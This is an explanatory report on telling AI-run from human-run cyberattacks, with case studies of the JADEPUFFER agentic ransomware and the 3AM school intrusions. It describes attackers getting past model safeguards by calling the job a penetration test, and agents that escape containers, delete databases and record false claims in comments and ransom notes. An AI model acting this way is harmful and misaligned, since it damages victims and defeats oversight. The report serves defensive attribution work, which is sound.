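# Detecting autonomous AI in ransomware, botnets and disinformation campaigns

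## Why AI-run and human-run operations look alike

Attribution means finding out who or what carried out an operation, such as a cyberattack or a propaganda campaign, and how confident to be in the answer. Until recently the answer was a person or a group of people, however much software they used. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have complicated this because, with the right software around them, they can run commands on a computer, read the results and choose what to do next. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. An intrusion of that kind leaves many of the same traces on the victim's machines as one in which a person typed every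 command.

### Ransomware, botnets and influence operations

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can open them without a key, which the attackers offer to sell. Many groups also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. Before encrypting the files, the attackers have to get into the network, collect passwords and find the important machines, including the backups. Trend Micro, a security company, notes that a person always picked the target, bought or otherwise obtained access, deployed the tools and extorted the victim.

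A botnet is a collection of hijacked devices, often home routers, cameras and servers, that an attacker controls through a channel called command and control. The devices' owners usually notice nothing. Attackers use botnets to flood websites with traffic, send spam, guess passwords and hide where other attacks come from. Software does nearly all of this work, and it works the same way on every device. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who study how to detect AI-run attacks, point out that this uniformity is a weakness because defenders can stop every infected machine at once with one patch or by recognising one pattern in the code or traffic.

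An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion through accounts or outlets whose operators hide their identity. Typically, the operators invent a few hundred people, give them photographs and opinions, and have them repost one another and link to websites that pass for local news. The posts may even be true, since the deception is about who is speaking. Writing used to be the main expense, because operators needed a lot of text in the right language and in believable voices.

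### How an agent works

A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it needs a harness, which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines as the scaffolding around a model: the loop, the tools, the management of what the model reads, and the guardrails. An agent is a model inside a harness.

The operator, the person or group that starts the operation, writes a goal. The harness sends that goal to the model with a list of available tools. The model replies with text that names a tool and gives, for example, a command to run. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which writes the next command based on the last result. This cycle is called the agentic loop. The harness also determines whether to prompt the model again or stop, as Modular's *Agent harnesses* explains.

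This arrangement is hard to investigate partly because its parts can be in different places. The model can run in a vendor's data centre and the harness on the operator's computer, while the effects appear on the victim's network, so three parties each hold part of the record. A person can also review the model's commands before they run. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, and found a component that can hold risky commands until the user approves them. A victim could not tell whether anyone had reviewed a command.

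### Four questions

The word "AI attack" runs together several things that need separate evidence:

1. Did a language model take part?
2. Did the model choose the steps, or did a person?
3. Which model was it, and whose?
4. Did any person intend the outcome?

The answers can be far apart, as in this invented example. A dental practice finds an intruder's session in its file server's log. At 02:14 the intruder tries to copy the patient database but lacks permission. Fifty seconds later, the intruder enters two more lines. The first is an English sentence, "Here is the corrected command, which avoids the permission error." The server can't run a sentence, so it logs an error. The second line is a working command that copies the database.

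The sentence in the log is how a chatbot introduces an answer to its user, so a language model took part unless someone planted the sentence to mislead. The log doesn't show whether a person was directing the model at the time. A harness may have passed on the model's whole reply without trimming it while no one was supervising. Or an intruder may have copied one line too many from a chat window, which fifty seconds is enough time to do. The sentence doesn't identify the model, which could be a paid service or a free model running on a laptop. The operator's intent is also unclear. They may have wanted patient records to sell, or they may be an IT contractor who told an agent to back up another client's database and gave it the wrong address.

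In real cases, different facts are missing. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, in which up to eight agents worked over four days and compromised at least 85 accounts. The Israeli security firm Dream called it near-autonomous. The attackers had bypassed the model's safeguards by labelling the job an authorised penetration test (a break-in that a system's owner commissions to check its defences), which strongly suggests intent. Yet Dream could not determine which model they had used. In the Hugging Face intrusion of the same summer, the model's developer is known, but no person appears to have ordered the attack.

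Whether a person or the model chose the steps is also a matter of degree. Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it initiated itself, and those nobody can classify. If an operator tells an agent to fetch a customer list and the agent picks which flaw in which server to exploit, the agent has chosen the step, although a person chose the goal. "Autonomous" therefore best describes a stretch of activity in which the model, and no person, chose the steps, whether or not somebody wanted the result.

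### AI-generated, AI-assisted and AI-operated attacks

The security company Bitdefender uses a simpler division, which Baciu explains in *3AM Hits European Schools*, an investigation into a ransomware attack. In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malware itself, often in bulk. In an AI-assisted attack, people still develop the tools themselves, but AI speeds up their work. In an AI-operated attack, the model carries out the intrusion by choosing and writing commands, reading the results and adjusting. The first two labels describe how somebody made the malware, and only "AI-operated" describes who or what is running the attack.

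People often take evidence for one label as evidence for another. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes a backdoor (a program that lets attackers back into a system) used by affiliates of the ransomware group RansomHub. Its code had well-structured classes, meaningful variable names and robust error handling, which ISACA treats as hallmarks of AI-generated output. Even if AI did write the code, that wouldn't show whether a person or an AI installed the backdoor.

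Some malware is hard to classify under this scheme. LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency team documented in 2025, queried a language model while it ran and received attack commands, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. For the attack to count as AI-operated by Baciu's definition, the model would also have to read the results and adjust. Baciu's own case also fits no single label and ended up as a "hybrid", with some parts that look like a person's work and others that look like an agentic loop.

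### Sources of the resemblance

The evidence that would settle most of these questions is on machines the victim never sees. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, call this the observability gap. The victim can see the harmful actions, the source accounts and the network traffic. The model's vendor has the prompts and outputs, linked to an account, but can't see what the agent then did. Chocron and colleagues add that agents act through many of the same accounts and networks as people and produce many of the same kinds of metadata. Victims outside hacking also have a limited view. A romance-scam agent may be talking to hundreds of people, each of whom sees only their own conversation with an attentive stranger.

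Investigators can learn much more if they obtain the operator's computer. On a machine running OpenClaw, Gruber and Hilgert could often trace a user's message through part of the model's written reasoning to the resulting command. But OpenClaw does not keep the exact text the model was given at each moment, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its output. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for preserving evidence about AI agents, therefore treats an agent's account of itself as something to be explained, not as testimony.

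The tools are mostly the same too. Intruders of all kinds prefer programs already on the victim's machines, a practice called living off the land, because those programs raise less suspicion than custom malware. In Bitdefender's study of about 700,000 security incidents, 84% of the high-severity attacks involved such programs, according to Baciu. The figure dates from 2025, when Bitdefender's researchers also wrote in The Hacker News (2025) that manual hacking lay behind most modern attacks, so it is close to a baseline for human attackers. Either a person or an AI agent would be expected to work through PowerShell, the command language that comes with Windows.

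AI agents can also attack without secret flaws. The main system in Google's November report, which Google named exploit_agent, compares the code of widely used software before and after a patch, infers what the patch fixed, and then writes and runs an attack on that flaw. Such attacks work on machines that haven't been updated, which human attackers have long targeted too. Google also saw attackers using CAIRN and PentAGI, two open-source frameworks for automated hacking. Anyone can download them, so traces of either do little to identify the attacker.

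Speed and volume alone are poor signs of AI. Lee cites a count by Taiwan's National Security Bureau of 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024, far more than people could make by hand. QScan, a scanning platform whose domains the US Justice Department seized in August 2026, belonged to a contractor group that had been operating since 2018. Lee describes it as industrialised reconnaissance that human engineers built years before anyone considered using an AI agent for the job. Code that keeps changing is also a poor sign, because some malware has long altered itself with each infection.

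An ordinary script cannot find another way when something unexpected goes wrong. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) treats this ability to adapt as what separates agents from conventional attack automation. People adapt too, so the telling sign of an agent is adapting faster than a person could. Detecting this requires a detailed log with accurate timestamps.

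Even that combination could come from a person who keeps a chatbot open in one window and the victim's machine in another, pasting the model's commands across and the errors back. The victim's records would show the model's phrasing and corrections even though a person carried out every step. Baciu, who had no access to the attacker's machine, could not rule this out for the 3AM ransomware attack, though the timing of the retries bears on how likely it is.

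Finally, models learned to write from people, so their code resembles the code in public repositories and their social media posts resemble those people write. Tidy variable names and careful error handling, for example, are also what programming teachers ask of their students. Human operators have also been adopting AI. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said in 2026 that every threat actor can now be assumed to use AI in some capacity. If so, proof that a model took part will soon reveal little about whether an AI or a person ran the operation.

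Harmless agents can also be mistaken for malicious ones. Sophos, another security company, reviewed a set of suspected AI cases and found that 25 were ordinary AI tools for software developers that had set off behavioural alarms. How much such false alarms matter depends on the base rate, the share of observed activity that is of the kind being looked for.

### What happens to the traditional clues

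Investigators of human operations have relied on a fairly stable set of clues. They trace the servers, domain names and payment accounts that operators rent or register and often reuse. They also compare tools. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that shared code connected Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame, three pieces of malware that had seemed to be separate campaigns. Operators also develop habits, such as a favourite order of commands, and keep working hours. Activity that stops every evening and weekend suggests a time zone and perhaps an office. Comments, spelling mistakes and keyboard settings give clues to the operators' language.

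*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which covers autonomous weapons and cyber operations, sets the threshold for technical attribution to a state at a preponderance of converging independent markers, none of which would suffice alone. Human operators' hours, coding style and language come from different parts of their lives. But if an agent runs the operation, one piece of software may produce all three, in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence.

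Working hours probably lose the most value as evidence. An agentic loop can keep running after its operator stops work, so the times of individual commands no longer show when or where the operator works. The times when jobs start, or when a harness waits for its operator to answer, may still show this.

Language weakens more unevenly as a clue. A model can write fluent French or Korean for an operator who speaks neither, which removes the awkward phrasing that used to give away foreign propagandists and senders of phishing emails. Other traces of language can remain. In the attack that Google considers fully automated, the attribution to Russian speakers rests on Russian comments in the code, Otto reports, including one in a configuration file with an instruction to enter access keys there and not in a chat. Either a person or a coding assistant could have written that comment, but unless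 it was planted, it suggests that somebody expected a reader of Russian. Google's researchers did not name a group or a state.

Much of the argument about tools and habits is still a forecast. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to vary their code and behaviour so much that the patterns defenders rely on will be harder to establish and will become outdated sooner. They have early evidence, such as PROMPTFLUX, malware that instructed a Google model to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour. Gruber and Hilgert's experiments support the forecast only in part. When they gave OpenClaw the same request twice, it could leave different traces. A request for a reminder, for example, sometimes produced a scheduled task and sometimes an edit to a text file. But the configuration files, directory layouts and credential stores, which come from the harness rather than the model's choices,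 stayed the same from run to run. When anyone can download a harness, these traces are better evidence of which harness was used than of who used it.

Infrastructure remains the most reliable evidence, because an agent still needs servers and a ransom still has to be paid to somebody. Chocron and colleagues consider existing methods, which combine platform records, infrastructure logs, financial trails and legal process, sufficient for individual incidents. They worry that agents will generate cases faster than people can work through them, since each case takes a separate investigation across several organisations. Agents that rely on a hosted model also leave a record that human attackers do not, because the vendor logs every model call and the account behind it. An operator can avoid this by running a model on private hardware, or can leave each vendor with only part of the record by dividing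 the work among several. One campaign against the Mexican government used both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so neither company could see the whole campaign.

### Why the answer matters

The right response to an intrusion depends on who or what is running it. Blocking the one route that a botnet uses may end the attack, but an AI agent may try something else within a minute of being blocked. ITPro describes a case in which attackers used agents to go from compromising a cloud resource to a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Google's incident responders thought the difference large enough to publish separate advice for such intrusions in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). Conversely, a company that wrongly blames a runaway AI for an attack may stop looking for the person who still has its passwords.

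Liability depends more on intent and authority. Chocron and colleagues distinguish intentional harm, where an operator deploys an agent to cause damage, from unintentional harm, where the operator had a legitimate purpose but the agent misread its goal, was misconfigured, or was redirected by text on a web page (prompt injection). They note that this distinction does not decide whether the operator is responsible. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion is an early test of that point. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable given how OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous. This argument does not require anyone at the company to have intended the attack. Tracing an agent's authority back to a person is also difficult, since according to *HANSARD* no identity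 standard now in production use does so.

A vendor that can find the account behind an agent can warn its owner, slow the agent down or shut it off, preserve the logs and answer a court order, but the victim first has to know which vendor to contact. Chocron and colleagues note that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its systems, but nothing in the traffic gave it a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. If the model runs on the attacker's own hardware, no vendor is monitoring the calls and the victim has nobody to warn.

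## JADEPUFFER: a ransomware attack attributed to an AI agent

On 1 July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig described an extortion attack that, in its assessment, a language model carried out from the break-in to the ransom note. In *JADEPUFFER*, Michael Clark (2026), who directs threat research at Sysdig, calls it the first documented case of agentic ransomware. JADEPUFFER is the company's name for whoever was behind the attack. Sysdig published much of the captured code, some of it with timestamps to the second, so outsiders can check how well the evidence supports its assessment.

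### The attack

The attacker got in through an internet-facing server running Langflow, an open-source program for building applications on language models. The server had a known flaw that let anyone run code on it without logging in. The attacker used this flaw to send more than 600 small Python programs, which Sysdig calls payloads.

The early payloads searched the Langflow server for passwords and access keys, copied its database and probed for other services within reach, including a file store that still had its default password. The attack then moved to its real target, a separate production server running the MySQL database and Nacos, a service that supplies settings to a company's other programs. There the agent gave itself an administrator account, encrypted all 1,342 Nacos configuration records and deleted the originals. It left a ransom demand with a Bitcoin address and an email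 contact in a new database table, then deleted whole databases.

The code generated a random encryption key, printed it once and did not save it or send it anywhere. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) compares ordinary ransomware to a burglar who changes the lock but keeps a spare key, and argues that this attack could never have paid out. Clark likewise concludes that the victim could not recover the records even by paying. That may be slightly too strong, because the agent corrected its mistakes by reading what its code printed, so the key may survive in the harness's logs or in the notes of a person who was watching.

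Sysdig could follow the attack because the commands passed through the Langflow server, which was probably a honeypot, a decoy that records what attackers do. Clark does not call it a honeypot, but writes that a stolen file landed "inside the jail", and later said in an interview for The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) that Sysdig had planted text in the system for intruders to find. The database server belonged to a third party, and Sysdig's published evidence of the damage there consists of the attacker's commands, not the victim's records. According to Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026), no government agency or independent authority has confirmed the incident.

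### Comments in the code

The payloads were full of comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. One comment described a list of databases to delete as "High-ROI" (high return on investment). Another payload printed a remark that one database was the largest and should also be deleted. Clark argues that people don't annotate throwaway commands, but that language models do so by default.

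This is plausible, although Sysdig gives no figures for how often human intruders leave such comments. More importantly, comments, like the tidy code of the RansomHub backdoor, are evidence only about who wrote the code. A person could have asked a chatbot for the scripts days before running them.

The content of the comments is more revealing because it mentions which database was the largest, which nobody could have known before seeing the victim's databases. The payloads were therefore probably written during the attack rather than scripted in advance. But this doesn't show that an AI agent was acting on its own, because a person pasting code from a chatbot would have sent the same comments.

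The comments are also an unreliable record of events. The one about high-ROI databases includes a claim that the attacker had already backed up their data to another server. Clark found no evidence of a backup on that server and treats the claim as the agent's own assertion. An investigator who believed it might wrongly tell the victim that the attacker had a copy of the data.

Clark also notes that the agent wrote a small file to mark one stage as finished before it began encrypting, and considers this untypical of a fixed script. Ordinary scripts often write such markers too, so the file adds little to the evidence that an AI agent ran the attack.

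### The failed login

The most useful evidence comes from a mistake the agent made while giving itself an administrator account in Nacos. It wrote a new user directly into the database. Nacos stores each password as a scrambled version called a hash, and the agent's code called a separate program to compute one. Clark thinks this program may have returned nothing, which would have left the new account with a blank in place of its hash. The sequence was as follows:

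| Time (UTC) | What the agent did | Seconds since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | Created the administrator account | – |
| 19:34:36 | Tried to log in and failed | 12 |
| 19:34:48 | Tried the default Nacos login and computed a hash for a simpler password | 12 |
| 19:35:07 | Deleted the account and created it again, computing the hash in a different way | 19 |
| 19:35:18 | Logged in successfully | 11 |

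Sysdig emphasises the 31 seconds between the failed login and the 15-line corrective code. The agent ran another test 19 seconds before the correction appeared, so whoever or whatever wrote it had only that long to respond to the test.

A script can do this if its author foresaw the problem and included a fallback. A script could also handle any one of Sysdig's other examples this way. When a file store replied in a different format from the one requested, the next payload read the new format. When Nacos did not use its default signing key, the agent gave up on forging a login token. When links between tables stopped the agent from deleting a database, it switched off the check that enforces them and tried again. Each problem has a standard remedy, but it would be unusual for a script's author to have prepared for all of them.

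A person working alone would not have had time to write the correction. The part of the corrective code that Clark reproduces is more than 400 characters long and would take a fast typist about a minute to enter. Editing the earlier code would be quicker, but the person would also have to work out what had gone wrong.

A person relaying commands from a chatbot is harder to rule out, and Baciu could not rule this out for the 3AM attack either. A practised person might be able to copy the output into a chat window, wait for new code and send it within 19 seconds, but they would then have to complete the next step in 11 seconds. At the pace in the table, sending 600 payloads would take more than two hours without a break. A person would have little reason to do this by hand, since free software can do the copying.

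Sysdig did not publish a human baseline, however. Crystal Morin, a strategist at the company, told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that a person could not even understand the problem in 31 seconds, and Clark says in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that no human matches the agent's speed. Neither cites a test. A simple one would be to time professional penetration testers on the same broken login, with and without a chatbot. Data on the time between all 600 payloads would also help, because Sysdig picked this sequence as its clearest example.

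Even with a baseline, the timing could not rule out that a person approved each command before it ran, since eleven seconds is long enough to press a key. In that case, the model would still have devised the steps.

Clark also credits the agent with diagnosing the fault accurately. But the correction changed both the password and how the hash was computed, so the successful login doesn't show which change mattered. There is stronger evidence that the agent quickly made specific attempts at repair than that it understood the fault.

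### The response to planted text

Clark reports that the agent read free text on the target system and then took an action that made sense only if it had understood the text. This happened again in sessions weeks apart. Clark told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that Sysdig hides the location of a resource in an encoded paragraph of ordinary prose, sometimes in a rare language, and watches whether the intruder goes there.

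This is Sysdig's best evidence that a language model took part. An ordinary script searches for fixed patterns, such as the format of a web address, and the paragraph doesn't contain one. A person could decode the paragraph, translate it and follow the directions, but few intruders would go to that trouble during an attack.

The test can't distinguish an agent from a person using a chatbot, because a person who pasted the bait text into a chatbot would get the same directions. The time between finding the text and acting on it might help, but Sysdig has not published it. Sysdig has also not published the text or the agent's response, perhaps because bait stops working once attackers know about it. Outsiders can check the login sequence, but they have to take this part of the case on trust.

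### The Bitcoin address

The Bitcoin address in the ransom note appears in developer documentation as an example of a common address format, so it occurs many times in the text language models learn from. It is also a working address, for which Clark counts 737 confirmed transactions that brought in about 46 bitcoin over the years. Whoever controls the address immediately moved every deposit elsewhere.

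Clark says the model may have reproduced the address from its training data, in which case the money would go to a stranger who collects whatever arrives. Alternatively, the operator may control the address and have given it to the agent. Clark says Sysdig's data doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The first possibility seems much more likely. An address of this kind encodes a 160-bit number derived from the conditions for spending the money, so two people will not arrive at the same one by chance. To control it, the operator would have to be the person who created the documentation's example or have obtained that person's keys. A third possibility is that a person copied the example as a placeholder and forgot to replace it.

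The note contained other mistakes. It claimed AES-256 encryption, which is stronger than MySQL's default. It also said that the attacker had encrypted customer data, whereas the code that created the note had encrypted only configuration records. These mistakes suggest that nobody checked the note before the agent posted it, but they are weak evidence about who or what wrote it. Models often fill gaps with plausible details, but careless people also copy templates, and scripts repeat their authors' mistakes.

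### The password and the missing instructions

The agent logged in to the victim's MySQL server as root, the account with full control. Sysdig did not see it obtain the password, and Clark gives the origin as unknown. CyberScoop infers that a person had obtained the password in an earlier compromise. If so, somebody had probably chosen this database before the agent started, and the Langflow server was mainly a place to attack it from. But an agent could have found the password in an earlier session that Sysdig did not record.

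Clark told CyberScoop that a person had set up the operation, pointed it at a victim and provided its servers. The servers are good evidence that a person was involved, because somebody normally has to rent or hijack them. The claim that a person chose the victim is more of an inference, since Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions.

Determining who chose the steps depends heavily on those instructions. An operator might have written one sentence telling the agent to find valuable databases and extort their owners. Another might have supplied the database's address, the root password, a list of stages and the wording of the ransom note, leaving the agent to write the code and deal with errors. The captured payloads could look much the same in both cases. They show that decisions about code and repairs were made during the attack, but either the operator or the model could have made the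 overall plan.

It is also unknown which model the attacker used. CyberScoop reports that Sysdig found evidence of several models, but the only detail it gives is that the agent accessed keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini while searching the victim's systems. The agent could have used those keys later, but they don't show which model it was already running on. Clark raises the possibility that attackers run their agents on stolen access. In that case, even the model vendor's records would lead first to another victim.

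### The dispute over "fully agentic"

Many reports claimed more autonomy for the AI than the evidence supported. The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026) said that there was "no human at the keyboard". OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database with an AI-generated summary, said that the AI had acted "without human intervention". By Clark's own account, however, a person set up the attack and chose the victim.

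Aaron Walton, who works on threat intelligence at the security company Expel, made this objection within days, in comments published in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026). Walton complains that second-hand reports lost sight of the operator. Sysdig had named the operator JADEPUFFER, but people were applying the name to the agent. Walton worries that this shifts blame from criminals to software, and makes people fear AI that chooses its own targets when a person who can be held to account still directs the attacks.

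Sysdig contributed to the confusion, because Clark introduces JADEPUFFER as an operator but later refers to "JADEPUFFER's system prompt", which only an agent would have. Clark still comes close to agreeing with Walton on the main point. Asked whether people were directing such agents, Clark told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that there is always a human behind them, and that how the person starts the agent doesn't really matter. Sysdig uses "end-to-end" to mean that a model made the decisions from break-in to ransom note, while Walton is talking about who launched the attack and is responsible for it, so both can be right. Expel offers no separate evidence about how closely anyone was directing the agent once the attack had begun.

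Walton also argues that the operator was unskilled, because they let the agent encrypt a system without making sure the key was stored and didn't supply a Bitcoin address of their own. The evidence also fits a capable operator who started the agent and didn't check its work. The difference matters for predicting the next attack, since a capable operator would soon fix the problem.

A more practical objection is that the label changes little for defenders. Heath Renfrow of Fenix24, a breach recovery company, told Muncaster (*Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware*, 2026) that organisations shouldn't focus only on whether an attacker is AI-powered, because the stolen passwords and destroyed data are the same either way. The remedies are also familiar, such as installing updates and keeping databases off the open internet. Renfrow accepts that an agent can do hours of work in minutes.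 Morin said the attack on the production database took about 30 minutes, which she considered long enough for a well-prepared defender to step in.

Whether JADEPUFFER was "first" also depends on the definition. PromptLock, an earlier example of AI-powered ransomware, turned out to be a university prototype, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*. By August, Sysdig was tracking more than 100 attackers that it considered agentic, most of which had stopped at break-ins and stolen passwords. In Clark's view, JADEPUFFER stood out because it went much further.

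### The second attack

JADEPUFFER soon returned to the same Langflow server. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 20 July 2026) describes a much better tool, a compiled ransomware program called ENCFORGE. It targets about 180 file types, including formats for trained AI models and their training data. It also handles keys properly, encrypting each one with a public key built into the program, so whoever holds the matching private key can restore the files.

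Clark calls the email address in the new ransom note the strongest link between the attacks, but Sysdig had published that address in its first report, so anybody could have copied it. The attacks also came from the same IP address and hit the same server, which would have been harder to imitate. Morin said on the podcast that both notes contained the same Bitcoin wallet, but the second note, as Clark reproduces it, has no wallet and tells victims to write for payment instructions.

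This time the agent tried and failed to download ENCFORGE to the server. It then wrote a script to break out of the container, the sealed-off environment in which Langflow was running, and revised the script six times in about five and a half minutes. Clark regards this as the same behaviour as the 31-second login repair, applied to a harder problem. The revisions are weaker evidence of autonomy than the repair, because the gaps between versions ranged from 22 seconds to almost two and a half minutes, which would give a person with a chatbot plenty of time to make the changes.

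The agent may also have been solving the wrong problem. It had requested a file named "lockd" from the attacker's server, but Sysdig's researchers found that the server offered the program only under a name beginning with a dot. The final scripts tried to copy the program from the folder where the agent had just found it missing. If the file had the same name during the attack, a person who had put it there and was watching could have corrected the request in seconds. The mistake is therefore better evidence that nobody was watching than the speed of the revisions is.

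ENCFORGE shows little about who wrote it. Clark said on the podcast that it is very hard to tell whether AI built a program of this kind, though the attacker probably used AI. The working key system suggests that somebody now wanted to be able to sell the files back. It also makes an unskilled operator less likely, unless they bought the program or had a model write it. Yet the operator returned to a server whose previous break-in Sysdig had just publicly described, and used an internet address that Sysdig had listed, so they either had not read the report or didn't care.

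### Which of the four questions the evidence answers

A language model almost certainly took part in the attack. The main evidence is the response to planted text, and the comments about the victim's databases support this.

The model probably also chose most of the individual steps in the first attack. The login sequence and the number of payloads together make it unlikely that a person relayed commands by hand. The evidence would be stronger if Sysdig had timed people on the same task or published the full set of intervals. It is also better evidence that the model wrote and repaired code than that it chose the target, which a person may well have done in advance. A person could also have approved commands during the attack.

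Sysdig's evidence does not identify the model or the person behind the attack. CyberScoop reports that the actor's origins are unknown and that it does not overlap with any established ransomware group or state.

Somebody very probably intended an attack, because the agent relied on servers that someone presumably supplied, and JADEPUFFER returned with a program built for extortion. It is less clear whether that person intended what happened to the first victim. An operator who wanted a ransom had no reason to lose the key or send the payment to a stranger. Sysdig does not have the agent's instructions, so it cannot tell whether anybody told the agent to delete the databases.

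## The 3AM school intrusions: separating human steps from AI steps

Sysdig attributed almost every step of the JADEPUFFER attack to a language model. In November 2026, Bitdefender made a more limited claim about a ransomware attack on a group of British schools. According to Baciu, a person carried out some of the steps, while others look like the work of an agentic loop. A mixed attack is harder to analyse because investigators have to decide, for each stretch of activity, whether a person or an AI agent was choosing the commands.

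### The attack

The attacker was an affiliate of 3AM, a ransomware group whose developers let other criminals use their encryption program, usually for a share of the ransoms. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026) dates the attack to 10–19 September 2026. Bitdefender could not work out how the affiliate first got in. The earliest recorded activity was the theft of passwords from the schools' backup system. Over the following days, the affiliate tested connections to other machines, extracted more passwords, created two administrator accounts as back doors and stole 40 financial files. On 19 September, they linked three separate parts of the network, reached 50 machines and encrypted 37 of them.

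The tools are little help in determining whether a model took part. The affiliate mostly lived off the land, which Baciu considers standard for ransomware attacks, and added only the encryption program and a few public hacking tools. The length of the attack isn't much help either, because Sophos describes an earlier 3AM attack in which the intruder also spent nine days inside the network before trying to deploy ransomware. Bitdefender's case therefore rests on the timing and wording of the commands.

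### The timing of the retries

On 13 September the affiliate was trying to control other machines through Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI), a part of Windows that lets administrators run commands remotely. After one PowerShell command, they made three more attempts in just over two minutes:

1. After 41 seconds, they ran the same command again, unchanged.
2. After another 49 seconds, they ran it with a single call changed.
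3. After another 47 seconds, they gave up on PowerShell and rewrote the command for wmic, an older tool for using WMI.

Baciu reports the same pattern across nine retries. The delay before each was between 40 and 101 seconds, whatever the size of the change. Coker places these nine after the three above, but Baciu's wording suggests that the three are among the nine.

This points to a model because people and models differ in how long they take to write new text. Each delay consists of that writing time plus a roughly fixed time for running the command, getting the error back and deciding what to do. Someone who types five characters a second needs two seconds for a ten-character edit but 40 seconds for a new 200-character command. A language model can write either in a second or two, so a complete rewrite takes it little longer than a small edit.

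The argument depends on how steady the delays are, not how short. *Kriminelle Mensch-Maschine-Teamarbeit bei Ransomware-Attacke auf Schule in Großbritannien* (Ladner, 2026) goes too far in saying that only an agent could have read the errors and made the changes so quickly. An experienced administrator can read an error and change one word in 40 seconds, and repeating a command takes a couple of keystrokes. Baciu says only that a person writing the wmic version by hand would be expected to take noticeably longer.

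Baciu also compares the retries with new tasks, which took minutes to start. Before the retry sequence on 13 September, the commands were simpler and came two to sixteen minutes apart. Baciu thinks this pattern is consistent with a person choosing each new step and a model handling the retries.

This second pattern is weaker evidence of AI, because people working alone also tend to retry quickly and plan slowly. But it suggests that a person was involved. Typing simple commands would account for few of those minutes. Baciu thinks the person spent the rest reading the output and deciding what to do next, although they could also have been busy with another victim.

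The possible explanations would be expected to produce different rhythms:

| Who or what is working | Delay between retries | Delay between tasks | Other likely traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person typing | Very short for a repeat, longer as the amount of new text grows | Often minutes | Typing errors and quick corrections |
| A fixed script | Set by timers or by how long each command takes | Usually no extra pause | The same sequence on every machine |
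| An agentic loop | About the same for a small edit and a full rewrite | Short, unless the harness waits for a person | Changes that respond to each error, possibly for hours on end |
| A person pasting from a chatbot | Little affected by the amount of new text, but with time added for copying | Often minutes | Irregular pauses, stray chat text, incomplete pastes |

Steady delays make hand typing less likely but don't rule out the other explanations. A fixed script could try PowerShell twice, change one call and then fall back on wmic, with a time limit on each attempt. But a script with nine different retries ready would be unusually elaborate, and the slow, irregular commands beforehand would need a separate explanation. A person could also have pasted the commands from their own notes without using a model, and Bitdefender needs evidence from the commands themselves to rule that out.

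### Signs in the commands

One command called the web interface of Veeam, a popular backup program, but its port and login method differed from those in the vendor's manual. Baciu considers such errors typical of a person or an AI writing from memory. They also make it less likely that the command came from prepared notes, since an intruder who had used it before would probably have corrected it.

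Language models often write calls to other software that look right but don't work, but people also make this mistake when they misremember a call or copy instructions for a different version. The affiliate had also brought in a published script for Veeam, so the mistake could have come from public code. Investigators could search for the same wrong call online and ask several models to write the call without looking it up. If the models repeated the mistake and nobody had published it, a model would be by far the more likely source.

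The attacker's scripts also came in numbered revisions. A loop that rewrites a script after every error could produce these, but so could a conversation with a chatbot or a programmer numbering their own drafts. *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, by the security company Huntress, examines a script that an intruder used in June 2026 to map a victim's network. The script was titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack*. Huntress took this title as a sign that somebody had gone back and forth with an AI assistant until the script worked.

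Some of the 3AM commands labelled their output, and some created small files to confirm that a step had worked. Labels help a model tell apart several results returned as one block of text, but they help a person for the same reason. Confirmation files are even weaker evidence of AI, because WMI can start a program on another machine without sending back its output. Any intruder who wants to know whether the program worked has to look somewhere else, such as in a file.

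Together, these signs make it likely that a model wrote at least some of the commands. They are not fully independent, because a single model's habits could produce all of them. They also don't show whether software or a person passed the commands to the victim's machines.

### A person pasting from a chatbot

Baciu acknowledges that without the attacker's machine, Bitdefender could not document which model the attacker used or whether it ran locally or remotely. The company also could not tell whether a person was copying text between the model and the implant, the malware that received the commands.

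Other investigators have had better evidence. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, drew on records of prompts from attackers' own computers. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, investigated an attack and saw calls to several models at once, along with structured text files that passed information between agents and sessions. A person with one chat window would not need such files.

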